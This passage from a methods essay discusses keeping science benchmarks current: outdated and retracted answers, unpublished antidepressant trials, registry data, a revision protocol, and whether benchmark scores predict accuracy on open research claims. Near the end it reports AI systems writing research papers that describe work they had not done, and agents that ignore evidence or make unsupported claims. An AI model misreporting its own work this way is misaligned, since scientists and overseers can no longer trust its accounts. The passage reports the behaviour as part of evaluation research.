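The rate of reversal should be lower in a set with a strict threshold. The prompt required GPT-4o-mini to choose "supported" or "refuted" even when the reviewers' certainty was low. A strict threshold would exclude those cases, as well as the cautious 2019 conclusion about antibiotics. The table may also be missing some changes, because nobody checked all the labels on the 1,023 questions in the last row. In a random sample of 100 from the whole dataset, 8 labels were wrong.

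Questions that no longer have a settled answer deserve at least as much attention as those whose answer has reversed. In 2014 a Cochrane team concluded that probiotics prevent severe necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease, in premature babies, and that the evidence strongly supported a change in practice. The 2023 version rated the evidence as low to moderate and called for more large trials. A builder who listed the answer as "yes" in 2014, as could easily have happened, should now remove the item from the main set because the question is no longer settled. Changing the answer to "no" would be a mistake, because the newer review doesn't show that probiotics fail to prevent the disease.

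### Do models repeat the old answer?

Vladika and colleagues tested eight models, the newest from January 2025, on the 512 changed questions without web access. The models gave the outdated verdict between 32% and 41% of the time, which the researchers treat as a sign that the models had memorised old reviews. But a model guessing at random among the three verdicts would choose the outdated one 33% of the time, and one that always answered "not enough information" would choose it 46% of the time. The models' scores against the latest verdicts were also close to what guessing would produce. The models did badly on the changed questions, but these results are weak evidence that they had memorised old reviews.

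Other findings make the explanation more plausible. Anyone can search Dolma, the open collection of text used to train OLMo 2, one of the models. The name of Cochrane's journal appears there 144,493 times. The titles of older reviews generally appear more often than those of newer ones, probably because they have had longer to spread across the web. Some models also cited sources. When asked about probiotics for premature babies, Mistral 24B answered "supported" and cited the 2014 Cochrane review.

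A better test would include wrong answers that were never right, to show how often a model picks the outdated answer by chance. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built such a test, TempoMed-Bench, in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. It has 721 multiple-choice questions about recommendations that changed between two versions of a clinical guideline. The options are the current recommendation, the outdated one, two other plausible treatments or actions, and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time, the outdated one 15%, and the other two treatments or actions a combined 3%, so most of the wrong recommendations it chose had once been right. The smaller models chose the outdated option more often, up to 27% of the time.

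The models' accuracy fell gradually as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop at the training cut-off. Guan and colleagues suggest that newer guidance appears less often in training data. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a model knows a new answer just because its training cut-off is later than the change.

The date belongs in the item's record rather than in the question. A dated question, such as what the 2018 guideline recommended, never needs revision because its answer will not change. But when Guan and colleagues asked for the earlier recommendation in this way, accuracy fell to between 25% and 54% of its level on current recommendations. Such a question mostly tests whether a model remembers which document said what, while a scientist usually wants to know whether a claim is true.

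TempoMed-Bench is also about advice, which can change when a better drug comes on the market even if every earlier finding still holds. Its rate of outdated answers therefore doesn't apply directly to a set of scientific facts.

Access to current papers helps, though unevenly. Adding the abstract of the first PubMed search result raised five models' MedChangeQA scores by 3 to 16 points. On TempoMed-Bench, GPT-5 improved from 79.7% to 85.3% with one set of search tools but fell to 76.6% with another. In one failure that Guan and colleagues examined, the model had found the right guideline but also retrieved other documents that appeared to conflict with it.

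### What an old key does to good models

If nobody revises the answer key, a model can lose marks for giving a correct, current answer. In *When Benchmarks Age*, Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025) checked five general-knowledge tests released between 2017 and 2023 for outdated answers. One test still lists China as the country with the most people, although India has overtaken it. They looked only at questions whose answers can change, and compared the listed answers with what software found online in July 2025. Depending on the test, between 24% and 64% of the listed answers no longer matched.

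The top figure is hard to believe because it comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which even random answers would match about half the time. The search software also made mistakes, and people who checked a sample of its answers accepted only about 90%. But the direction of the effect on scores is clear enough. The eight models gave an answer that matched the online search but not the key on 8% to 24% of these questions. GPT-4o-mini, one of the more capable models in the study, lost marks this way on 17% to 24% of them, more than most of the others.

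Settled science changes much more slowly than populations do, but outdated answers accumulate. If 2% of the answers in a 300-item set go out of date each year, about 18 will be wrong after three years. Like other errors in the answer key, outdated answers distort the scores of the best models most.

### Retracted papers

Language models may miss test items whose sources have been retracted. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, tested three open models without web access on 161 retracted articles that had attracted unusual attention online. Journals had retracted all of them at least nine months before the models' training cut-offs. Given the title and abstract, the models identified only 12% to 18% of the articles as retracted, and the reasons they gave were usually wrong.

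The models may have learned slightly more about retractions than this suggests. Their answers often stated that nothing in the supplied text mentioned a retraction, so they may have used only the abstract and not their training. False alarms were rare, with 28 in nearly 49,000 answers about articles still in good standing. But when Thelwall asked whether articles contained clear errors in their methods, the models answered yes for most of them, and one did so for nearly all. The models are therefore useless for deciding which papers a builder should recheck.

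*Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example of a small open model, OLMo-3-7B, confidently repeating an invalidated claim, but one example can't show how common this is. Asking models directly whether a claim is out of date is no more reliable until somebody has checked their judgement. Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Scientific Fact-Checking*, asked models this about claims from language-technology papers, but had no correct labels to check the answers against.

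The builder should check every cited study against a list of retractions, such as Retraction Watch's. A match is a reason to review the item, because a retraction removes evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false. If a journal retracted one of the two trials behind an item, the reviewer would have to decide whether the other trial alone met the threshold for a settled fact.

### Trials that never reached a journal

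Some of the evidence against an answer may never appear in a journal. Antidepressants provide an unusually good measure of how much is missing, because a company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must report all its mid-stage and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 2008 Erick Turner's group compared the FDA's records with the published literature for 12 antidepressants approved between 1987 and 2002. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013.

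The FDA judged 38 of the 74 older trials positive, and all but one of those were published in a journal, according to *Effectiveness of antidepressants*. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports 23 trials with unpublished results. Only 11% of the trials that weren't positive were published in agreement with the FDA's conclusion. Together these figures imply that about 47 of the 51 published trials (92%) looked positive, although the FDA had judged only 51% of all 74 trials positive.

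| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trials in the FDA's records | 74 | 30 |
| Trials that the FDA judged positive | 38 | 15 |
| Other trials whose publication agreed with the FDA | 11% | 47% |
| Inflation of the effect size in journals | 0.10 | 0.05 |

The effect size in the last row is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation of the patients' scores. For the newer drugs, the average was 0.29 in the journals (95% interval 0.23 to 0.36) and 0.24 in the FDA's records (0.18 to 0.30). Reporting has improved, though with only 30 newer trials it is hard to tell by how much.

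Whether this bias matters for a test item depends on the item's wording. The claim that these drugs work better than placebo on average is safe, because both intervals exclude zero. The claim that the average effect is larger than 0.2 should not be in the set. It looks settled from the journals, whose interval lies entirely above 0.2, but the interval from the FDA's records includes 0.2. A builder also can't reduce all published results by a standard percentage, because the reduction for the older drugs ranged from 10% for fluoxetine to 41% for nefazodone.

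The bias can also make a rule that counts successful trials unreliable. A journal search for vilazodone, one of the newer drugs, would have found two trials, both positive. The FDA's records contain five more, all negative and unpublished. The Bayes calculation described earlier gives very different results for two successes in two trials and two in seven. A builder who knew about the five failures would probably have waited for more evidence. They don't prove that the drug is useless, because a trial with 100 patients in each group has only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect as small as 0.24.

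### What registries add and leave out

Public registries cover many more trials than the FDA's files, which include only drugs whose makers have sought approval. Reviewers can use registries to find unpublished studies and to detect *outcome switching*, in which researchers plan to judge a trial by one measure and then emphasise another that gave a better result. Turner and colleagues found two desvenlafaxine trials that had failed on the main measure in the FDA's records but were published with significant results. If a registry entry names the main measure before the results are in, a reviewer can compare it with the one the published paper reports first.

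Registries have serious gaps, however. Eight of the 30 newer antidepressant trials have no registry number in Turner and colleagues' list. These include all five unpublished vilazodone trials, which a registry search would therefore have missed. Trial registration has been required only since 2005, and US law has required sponsors to report results only since 2007. For older drugs, the regulator's reviews are a better source.

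Other trials are registered but have no posted results. A reviewer should list these beside the item as missing evidence and consider their size. If the item rests on trials with 2,000 patients, and a trial of 5,000 finished three years ago but has no reported results, the claim is less secure than it appears from the published studies.

Software can turn registry results into claims. Zhang, Bornet and colleagues (2025) did this for CliniFact, described in *A dataset for evaluating clinical research claims in large language models*. They began with 57,422 trials that had results on ClinicalTrials.gov, the US registry, and kept those that compared two groups and reported a p-value for the main outcome. The software put each trial's treatment, comparison and outcome into a standard sentence, such as one stating that cilostazol is no worse than aspirin at preventing strokes. It then paired each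 claim with the abstract of a related paper. The dataset has 1,970 pairs from 992 trials.

The registry seems to be a much better source of null results than journals. Of the 8,679 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues extracted, 48% were statistically significant, compared with about 90% of claims in the social-science papers that Tyner and colleagues sampled. The fields are too different for a direct comparison, but the gap is in the direction one would expect if null results often go unpublished.

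CliniFact's labels are less suitable for an answer key. The software counted a result as positive if any of its p-values was below 0.05, so an ineffective treatment with five independent analyses would have about a 23% chance of a positive label. The claims also leave out which patients took part. Human reviewers agreed with only 80% of the labels in the test portion, where their corrections replaced the originals. CliniFact sensibly labels a non-significant result "inconclusive" instead of treating the claim as false, but each label still rests on one trial. A new registry result should therefore start a review of an item and never change its answer automatically.

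### Giving every item its own dates

Drug-safety researchers dealt with a similar problem by recording when each answer became known. In *A time-indexed reference standard of adverse drug reactions* (2014), Harpaz, Odgers and colleagues wanted to test whether software could spot side effects before regulators announced them. Older reference sets didn't record dates, so researchers could use them to test only for side effects that were already known. These can be easier to detect, because doctors may report more cases after a public warning.

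The team started with 975 safety changes that the FDA had approved for drug labels in 2013. They removed those that weren't really new or that software couldn't reasonably test, which left 91. They then merged closely related reactions. The final set has 62 drug-reaction pairs, each with the month of the label change, and 75 negative controls. A researcher can give a program only the data from before that month and measure how early it flags the reaction.

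The dates show when a warning became official, but the FDA requires only reasonable evidence, not proof, that a drug causes a reaction before adding the reaction to the label. The negative controls are pairs that the labels didn't mention, so they have the weakness described earlier for other drug-safety sets.

Dates are also hard to reconstruct afterwards. *Performance of the Self‐Controlled Case Series With Active Comparators* notes that there is little information about when side effects were added to British drug labels. Its method raised 14 alerts in data from 1997 and 1998, and 5 of them concerned side effects that weren't yet on the labels. An answer key based on the labels of the time would have counted those 5 early detections as false alarms.

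The builder of a settled-fact set should record two dates when writing each item: when the claim met the threshold and when somebody last checked it. The first date lets an evaluator separate items settled before a model's training cut-off from those settled later. The second shows which items nobody has checked for years.

### A working protocol

A small team can run the revisions in eight steps:

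1. *Watch for triggers.* Keep a list of the studies behind each item, their registry numbers and a saved literature search. Software can check monthly for new versions of a review, new registry results, replications and retractions. Challenges from outside specialists or from models also count as triggers.
2. *Assign a named reviewer.* One specialist is responsible for each field, has a deadline for every trigger and signs each decision.
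3. *Suspend the item.* If the new evidence could plausibly change the answer, the item stops counting for every model until the review is finished.
4. *Decide what to do.* Two specialists answer the question from the literature without seeing the old answer, as they did when the item was new. The reviewer then keeps the item, corrects it, updates it or retires it.
5. *Release changes in batches.* A version such as 2.1 has two numbers. The first goes up with a new freeze date, and the second goes up when the builder corrects errors without considering newer evidence.
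6. *Write a change log.* Each entry gives the old and new answers, the evidence, the reason, the date and the reviewer's name.
7. *Re-mark stored answers.* The evaluator applies the new key to each model's saved responses and publishes the result under the new version number.
8. *Archive retired items.* Their wording, answers and histories become public, so that outsiders can check the decisions.

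A new answer has to meet the same threshold as the old one. When a large trial contradicts an item, maintainers will usually retire it, because one trial is rarely enough to settle the opposite claim. This makes it easier to remove an item than to reinstate it with a different answer, which is appropriate because the key should contain only settled claims.

The reviewer shouldn't know how any model answered the item. Otherwise someone who favours one model, such as an employee of its developer, could influence the ranking by choosing which items to reopen. Audit-then-score carries the same risk, and in both cases a random audit of undisputed items reduces it.

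A new freeze date applies to the whole set, so a team that has checked only the 20 items that produced a trigger can't honestly move the date forward. Someone first has to run the saved search for each of the other 280 items, even if most searches take a few minutes and find nothing. A team without time for this should keep the old freeze date and publish only corrections.

A full change log would leak the questions in a private set. The builder can immediately publish the number of corrections, updates and retirements in each field, and withhold the rest until it retires the items. Releasing changes in batches also helps, because if a new version changed only one item, the change in a model's score would reveal whether its answer to that item matched the new key.

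If the evaluator saves each full response, and not just the mark, the responses can be marked again when the answer key changes but the question doesn't. If the reviewer rewords the question, the evaluator has to run the model again. If that is impossible because the company has withdrawn the model, the evaluator should leave the item out of comparisons that include that model.

### One revision, worked through

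Suppose version 1.0 of a set has 300 yes-or-no items. Model A got 276 right and model B got 279. A year later the team reviews every item and makes three kinds of change:

- Four listed answers were wrong from the start. A had given the correct answer to three of them and had repeated the key's mistake on one. B had repeated all four mistakes.
- New evidence changes five answers. A had given the old answer to four of these questions and the new answer to one. B had given the new answer to four and the old answer to one.
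- Six items no longer meet the threshold and leave the set. Each model had been marked right on five of them.

The team first corrects the four errors to produce version 1.1. Model A gains three marks and loses one, so its total rises to 278. Model B loses four and falls to 275. The team then applies the new evidence and removes the six items to produce version 2.0. Model A loses four marks, gains one and loses five from the retired items, which leaves 270 out of 294. Model B gains four marks, loses one and also loses five from the retired items, which leaves 273.

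| Version | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0, as first published | 276 of 300 (92.0%) | 279 of 300 (93.0%) |
| 1.1, errors corrected | 278 of 300 (92.7%) | 275 of 300 (91.7%) |
| 2.0, new freeze date | 270 of 294 (91.8%) | 273 of 294 (92.9%) |

The lead has switched twice, although neither model has changed or answered another question. All the gaps are well within the margin of error for a set of this size, so the evaluator shouldn't have declared a winner under any version.

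Version 1.1 replaces version 1.0, and anyone who quoted the original scores should correct them. Versions 1.1 and 2.0 both remain useful, for different purposes. Someone choosing a model today should use version 2.0, because it reflects the current evidence. Someone judging how well model A's developer had done a year earlier should use version 1.1, because the four answers that became wrong in version 2.0 agreed with the best evidence available at the time.

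Model A's developer may now try to teach it the five new answers. The evaluator should then run the whole set again, because teaching a model new facts can damage what it already knew. *SCIENCEMETER* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) tested five ways of adding recent papers to a model's knowledge. The best results averaged 72% of new claims learned and 86% of older ones kept. If model A learned all five new answers but lost 2% of the 270 it used to get right, its score would not improve.

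## Whether a good score predicts accuracy on new claims

A scientist who reads that a model got 270 of 294 settled items right probably wants to ask it about something else, such as whether a drug that did well in two small trials will do well in a large one. The answer key doesn't cover that claim, because nobody has settled it. To rely on the model's answer, she has to assume that a model accurate about settled claims is also accurate about *open claims*, those whose evidence doesn't yet meet the threshold.

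### Reasons to expect a link, and reasons to doubt it

Judging an open claim takes background knowledge, and a model that gets the background wrong will often get the claim wrong too. Suppose a prediction depends on five settled facts. A model with a 90% chance of knowing each fact will have all five right only 59% of the time, while one with a 98% chance will have them right 90% of the time. A low score is therefore a good reason to reject a model. Testing a model is also quick once the set exists, whereas an open claim can take years to resolve.

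A high score is much weaker evidence about a model's accuracy on new claims than a low score, because a model can know all the relevant facts and still combine them badly. In 1993, someone with perfect knowledge of the diet studies would probably have predicted, wrongly, that beta-carotene pills prevent lung cancer. A model can also answer many settled items from memory, which it can't do for a result that doesn't exist yet.

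A model can score well on settled claims by repeating the dominant view in the literature, because that view is nearly always right. This fails on open claims, which is another reason they are harder. In SCORE, the DARPA replication programme, every original result was positive, but only about half the papers replicated.

### Predicting which findings will replicate

Researchers can test judgement about open claims by collecting predictions before releasing replication results. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) reports the first round of a public competition that did this for automated methods. Ten teams estimated the probability that each of 132 claims from social and behavioural papers would replicate. They received the text of each claim, details of the paper and, where available, the effect size and p-value. They could use any automated method,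 including language models, and train their systems on hundreds of earlier replications.

The organisers marked the predictions with the Brier score, on which lower is better and a prediction of 50% for every claim scores 0.25. All ten teams did worse than that, even though the organisers counted only the best of up to three sets of predictions from each team. The teams beat random numbers, which average about 0.33.

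The Center for Open Science has since published results for two more rounds:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims with results | 132 | 130 | 41 |
| Share of claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat 0.25 | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

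The preprint *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports that median accuracy rose from 51% in round 1 to 63% in round 2, when the teams could train on the round 1 outcomes. Predicting that every claim would replicate would have been right 52% of the time in round 1 and 55% in round 2, so the typical system beat that baseline by about 8 points in round 2.

Round 3 used claims about health behaviour from a different replication project. The systems still separated stronger claims from weaker ones, but their most confident predictions were right much less often than they should have been. The organisers suggest that the systems had learned the higher replication rate of the earlier rounds. They also warn that 41 claims is a small sample. The top-rated fifth is only about 8 claims, and the teams may have picked many of the same ones. Even so, changing the source of the claims seems to have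 reduced the systems' accuracy, and moving from settled claims to open ones is a larger change.

Before round 3, the Center for Open Science set a target of scores consistently below 0.20. A forecaster could score about 0.20 by sorting the claims into two equal groups, giving each claim in one group a 72% probability and each claim in the other 28%, and being right about both rates. Forecasts this accurate would help a funder decide which studies to repeat first, but they are far below the standard for an answer key.

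SCORE had already tried three automated systems, called Synthetic Markets, MACROSCORE and A+, which Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues (2026) describe in *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability*. The developers used a large collection of claims and expert judgements, along with a limited number of replication results. The systems were meant to predict how experts would rate a claim. Their ratings matched the distribution of the experts' ratings modestly well, but they couldn't tell claims that replicated from claims that didn't. The answer key of a settled-fact set also records expert judgement, so a system can learn to match the key without learning to predict results.

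Earlier work had been more encouraging. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) describes a statistical model that correctly predicted 71% of replications in a preregistered test, using simple features such as sample size and effect size. The later results suggest that this accuracy doesn't carry over reliably to other collections of claims.

### Combining software with human traders

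Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, tried adding human judgement through prediction markets. Traders in these markets buy contracts on whether a study will replicate, and the closing price serves as the probability. Some traders were software programs trained on 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, such as its statistics, authors and journal. In April 2023, 97 researchers took part in markets on 30 SCORE claims, five in each of six fields, while the results were still unpublished. The team ran software-only and mixed markets on all 30 claims, and human-only markets on 15.

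The team concludes that the mixed markets, with a few exceptions, matched or beat the software alone. That conclusion rests partly on the mean absolute error, the average distance between the price and the outcome, which was about 0.45 for the mixed markets and 0.47 for the software. But this measure can reward overconfidence. Because 17 of the 30 claims replicated, someone who declared all 30 certain to replicate would have had an error of 0.43, lower than either.

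The Brier scores calculated from the published prices are about 0.249 for the software alone and 0.246 for the mixed markets, almost the same as the 0.25 from predicting 50% for every claim. The software rated all 30 claims as more likely than not to replicate, so it was right on the 17 that did. The mixed markets were right on 16. People trading without the software did about as well, with a Brier score of 0.244 on their 15 claims. Thirty claims are too few to rule out some skill, but these results give no good reason to trust either kind of market. The results also predate current language models.

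### Predicting the results of experiments

*SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) contains 405 questions, written by specialists, about experiments in papers that first appeared after 31 March 2025. Half the questions are about biology, a quarter about physics and a quarter about chemistry. Each describes the set-up and asks for the result, as a choice between options, a number or a short description. One experiment tested chemicals that protect the larvae of a marine worm during freezing. The question is which chemical gave the best survival after a three-minute exposure, and the answer is that all those tested individually did equally well.

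The team tested 15 models without web access, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right. A separate group of specialists in the relevant subjects averaged about 20%. Guessing on the multiple-choice questions and leaving the rest blank would score roughly 10 to 13%, assuming one right option per question.

The specialists were much better than the models at recognising which questions they could answer. They were right about 5% of the time when they thought nobody could predict the result without running the experiment, and about 80% of the time when they thought predicting it was very feasible. Their overall accuracy was only 20%, so at most a quarter of their answers can have been to questions they rated very feasible. The models were right about 20% of the time however confident they were, but they did better on questions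 the specialists considered feasible. A scientist may therefore learn more by asking a colleague whether a question is answerable than by asking the model how sure it is.

GPT-5.4's F1 score of about 0.70 on ProjectionBench, the May 2026 test built from recent materials papers, looks far better than the SciPredict results. Much of the difference probably comes from how the tests are scored. Lew and colleagues used GPT-5 to split each ProjectionBench prediction into separate claims and compare them with the paper's findings. A prediction can earn partial credit, which SciPredict doesn't give, and an irrelevant claim lowers the score only slightly unless it contradicts a finding. It would also help to know the score from always predicting that the new material performs better than the old one.

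Adding the null hypothesis (the statement of no effect that the experiment was meant to reject) to the topic and research question improved the predictions more than then adding the experimental procedure. This is plausible because a null hypothesis specifies the quantities the researchers compared, which narrows down what they could have found.

CUSP, another benchmark from May 2026, separates two skills that a single score would mix. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) describes how the team collected scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The natural-science ones come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*. To reduce leaks, the team dated each advance by the earliest version of the paper it could find, including preprints. A Russian news report, *ИИ научился объяснять открытия, но не предсказывать их* (2026), gives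 the results for 4,760 events later than the models' training data:

| | Choosing the mechanism behind an advance | Judging whether an advance would happen by a given date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.2% | 49.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 69.9% | 52.6% |

The models were well above chance in the first column and close to it in the second. They could pick out a plausible explanation for a result but couldn't reliably predict whether the result would occur. Web searches limited to earlier material helped when a model lacked information, but they didn't close the gap. Experts judged feasibility correctly 73% of the time, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o, an older model. The experts' score suggests the task is possible, unless they had already heard about some of the advances.

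More time to reconsider may not help much either. In *Science Prediction Universe* (2026), AI agents ranked experimental outcomes from best to worst. In 772 runs, the agent produced a complete ranking before submitting one, and in 317 of these it submitted a different ranking. On average, the changes did not affect accuracy. In 63 reports, the agent estimated how closely its ranking would match the real one, and these estimates were too high. The agents had typically checked whether their ranking changed much when they adjusted the weights in their formula, but not whether the formula measured anything that determined the outcome.

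Forecasts of general events have improved faster. In September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest with hundreds of entrants, and others came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. The questions covered matters such as whether an American state would restrict data centres, and a system can read news about these up to the day it answers. The best entrants also combined models from several companies or used data behind paywalls. This is a good reason to test the whole system that a scientist will use and not to treat older models' results as permanent limits, but it doesn't show that the same systems can predict experiments.

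### Comparing scores on settled and open claims

The most direct test would be to give the same models a set of settled facts and a set of open claims, wait for the open claims to resolve, and correlate the two scores. Nobody seems to have published such a study. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026), which is about tests of common sense, argues that in AI testing generally, researchers have done little to establish whether benchmark scores predict how useful a model will be.

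The nearest substitute comes from SciPredict, where accuracy on experimental results had a correlation of about 0.46 with scores on Humanity's Last Exam across 15 models. With so few models, the 95% interval is about −0.07 to 0.79, so the true relationship could be strong or absent. The exam is also a poor stand-in for a settled-fact set because many of its answers are disputed. The models ranged from the small Llama 3.1 8B to the flagships of the time, and across a range that wide, general ability alone would make scores on almost any two difficult tests correlate. There were still large exceptions. DeepSeek V3 predicted experiments fairly well despite a very low exam score, and GPT-5.2 did worse than its exam score suggested.

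In the same study, the specialists had listed background facts for each experiment, and the team turned these into questions. Every model answered more than 70% of the questions correctly, though none predicted more than 26% of the results. The two percentages aren't strictly comparable, because the background questions were probably much easier. But Sehwag and colleagues also found that nearly all the models predicted results better when the prompt included facts they could already recall, so the models evidently hadn't been using some relevant facts on their own.

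Results for newer models point the same way, though they concern honesty in research more than accuracy. Inc. Russia reports that researchers at Carnegie Mellon University gave nine AI systems 15 open problems in areas such as plasma physics and computational chemistry. About 114 of the 135 resulting papers failed an integrity check, usually because the system described work it hadn't done. Four of the systems also appear in the GPQA Diamond results from OpenAI's launch announcement:

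| | GPQA Diamond | Papers with no integrity violation, out of 15 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0% | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7% | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6% | 0 |

The order is the same in both columns, which would happen by chance about one time in twelve. But the scores in the first column are too close to separate the models reliably, while those in the second differ widely. Someone choosing between Astra and Claude Opus 5 on their GPQA scores could not have predicted that gap. The second column also has a serious weakness, because GPT-6 Astra was both the judge and the top scorer.

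A proper study would need about 29 models to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5. It would need more if the models all scored near the top on the settled-fact set, where small differences are mostly noise, or if many came from the same developer. A builder could start collecting the data with little extra work. Each time the evaluator runs the set, they could also ask the model for probabilities on 100 claims that researchers are currently testing, then score its answers as the results come in.

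### Right answers from unsound reasoning

A test that marks only answers can't show whether a model weighed the evidence or ignored it. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes a 2026 study of the steps AI agents took while solving problems. A team including N. M. Anoop Krishnan and Kevin Jablonka gave the agents laboratory problems, such as identifying the chemicals in an unknown solution. The agents could run experiments, some simulated and some on real equipment, and read the results. The team then annotated each step in 619 of the tasks.

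In 68% of the tasks, an agent ignored evidence at least once. In 53%, it made a claim without evidence. Agents used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time.

The 68% figure may be less bad than it sounds, because a long task gives an agent many chances to ignore evidence. If a task involved ten pieces of evidence and the agent ignored each one 11% of the time, it would ignore at least one in about 69% of tasks. The 26% figure is harder to discount. A scientist investigating an open claim will often get a result that contradicts her first idea, and an agent that sticks to that idea will mislead her. The study covered three language models, none of them a reasoning model (one trained to work through a problem in steps before answering), so newer systems may do better.

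On settled claims, a model's failure to weigh evidence can be almost invisible. A model that remembers the answer about beta-carotene could ignore every study it is given and still answer "no". A builder can test for this by inventing a compound and writing short summaries of imaginary studies. In one version, several diet surveys link the compound to better health and two large trials find harm. In another, the trials find a benefit and the surveys don't. A model that weighs the evidence should change its answer between the two versions. Passing shows only that a model can apply a known rule to tidy summaries, but a model that fails shouldn't be used to judge open claims.

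### Checking new claims afterwards

Specialists can also check what a system writes about open questions. Forethought's *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024) suggests that independent evaluators publish the share of an AI's statements they consider clearly true, debatable or clearly false. This tests the system on questions people ask it, and there is no answer key to leak.

The main disadvantage is the extra work. A settled-fact item can be reused for many models, but specialists must check each new batch of statements. The result is also uncertain. If specialists check a random 100 statements and approve 80, the margin of error from sampling alone is about 8 percentage points. Specialists also make mistakes, as Huang and colleagues found. Suppose they misjudge one in five true statements and one in five false ones. They would then approve 68% of the statements from a system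 that is right 80% of the time and 56% from one that is right 60% of the time, shrinking a 20-point difference to 12.

A specialist can rerun a calculation or look up a cited paper, but she can often judge only whether a prediction or a proposed explanation is plausible. An evaluator should therefore report the approval rate separately for each kind of statement. Software is not yet a good replacement for the specialists. In the Carnegie Mellon test, scientists always agreed with the AI judge about the direction of the research, but only around two-thirds of the time about scientific quality.

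Over time, these checks and the stored predictions form a record on open claims, which is probably better evidence than any score on settled ones. Results from human forecasters offer some support for this. According to *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026), people's accuracy in one season of a forecasting tournament had an average correlation of 0.70 with their accuracy in the next, higher than for any other measure tested. For individual forecasts, the correlation with earlier accuracy was only 0.13, partly because chance affects every outcome. A scientist could reasonably use such a record to choose between two systems, but she would still need to check a particular prediction before spending a year's funding on it.
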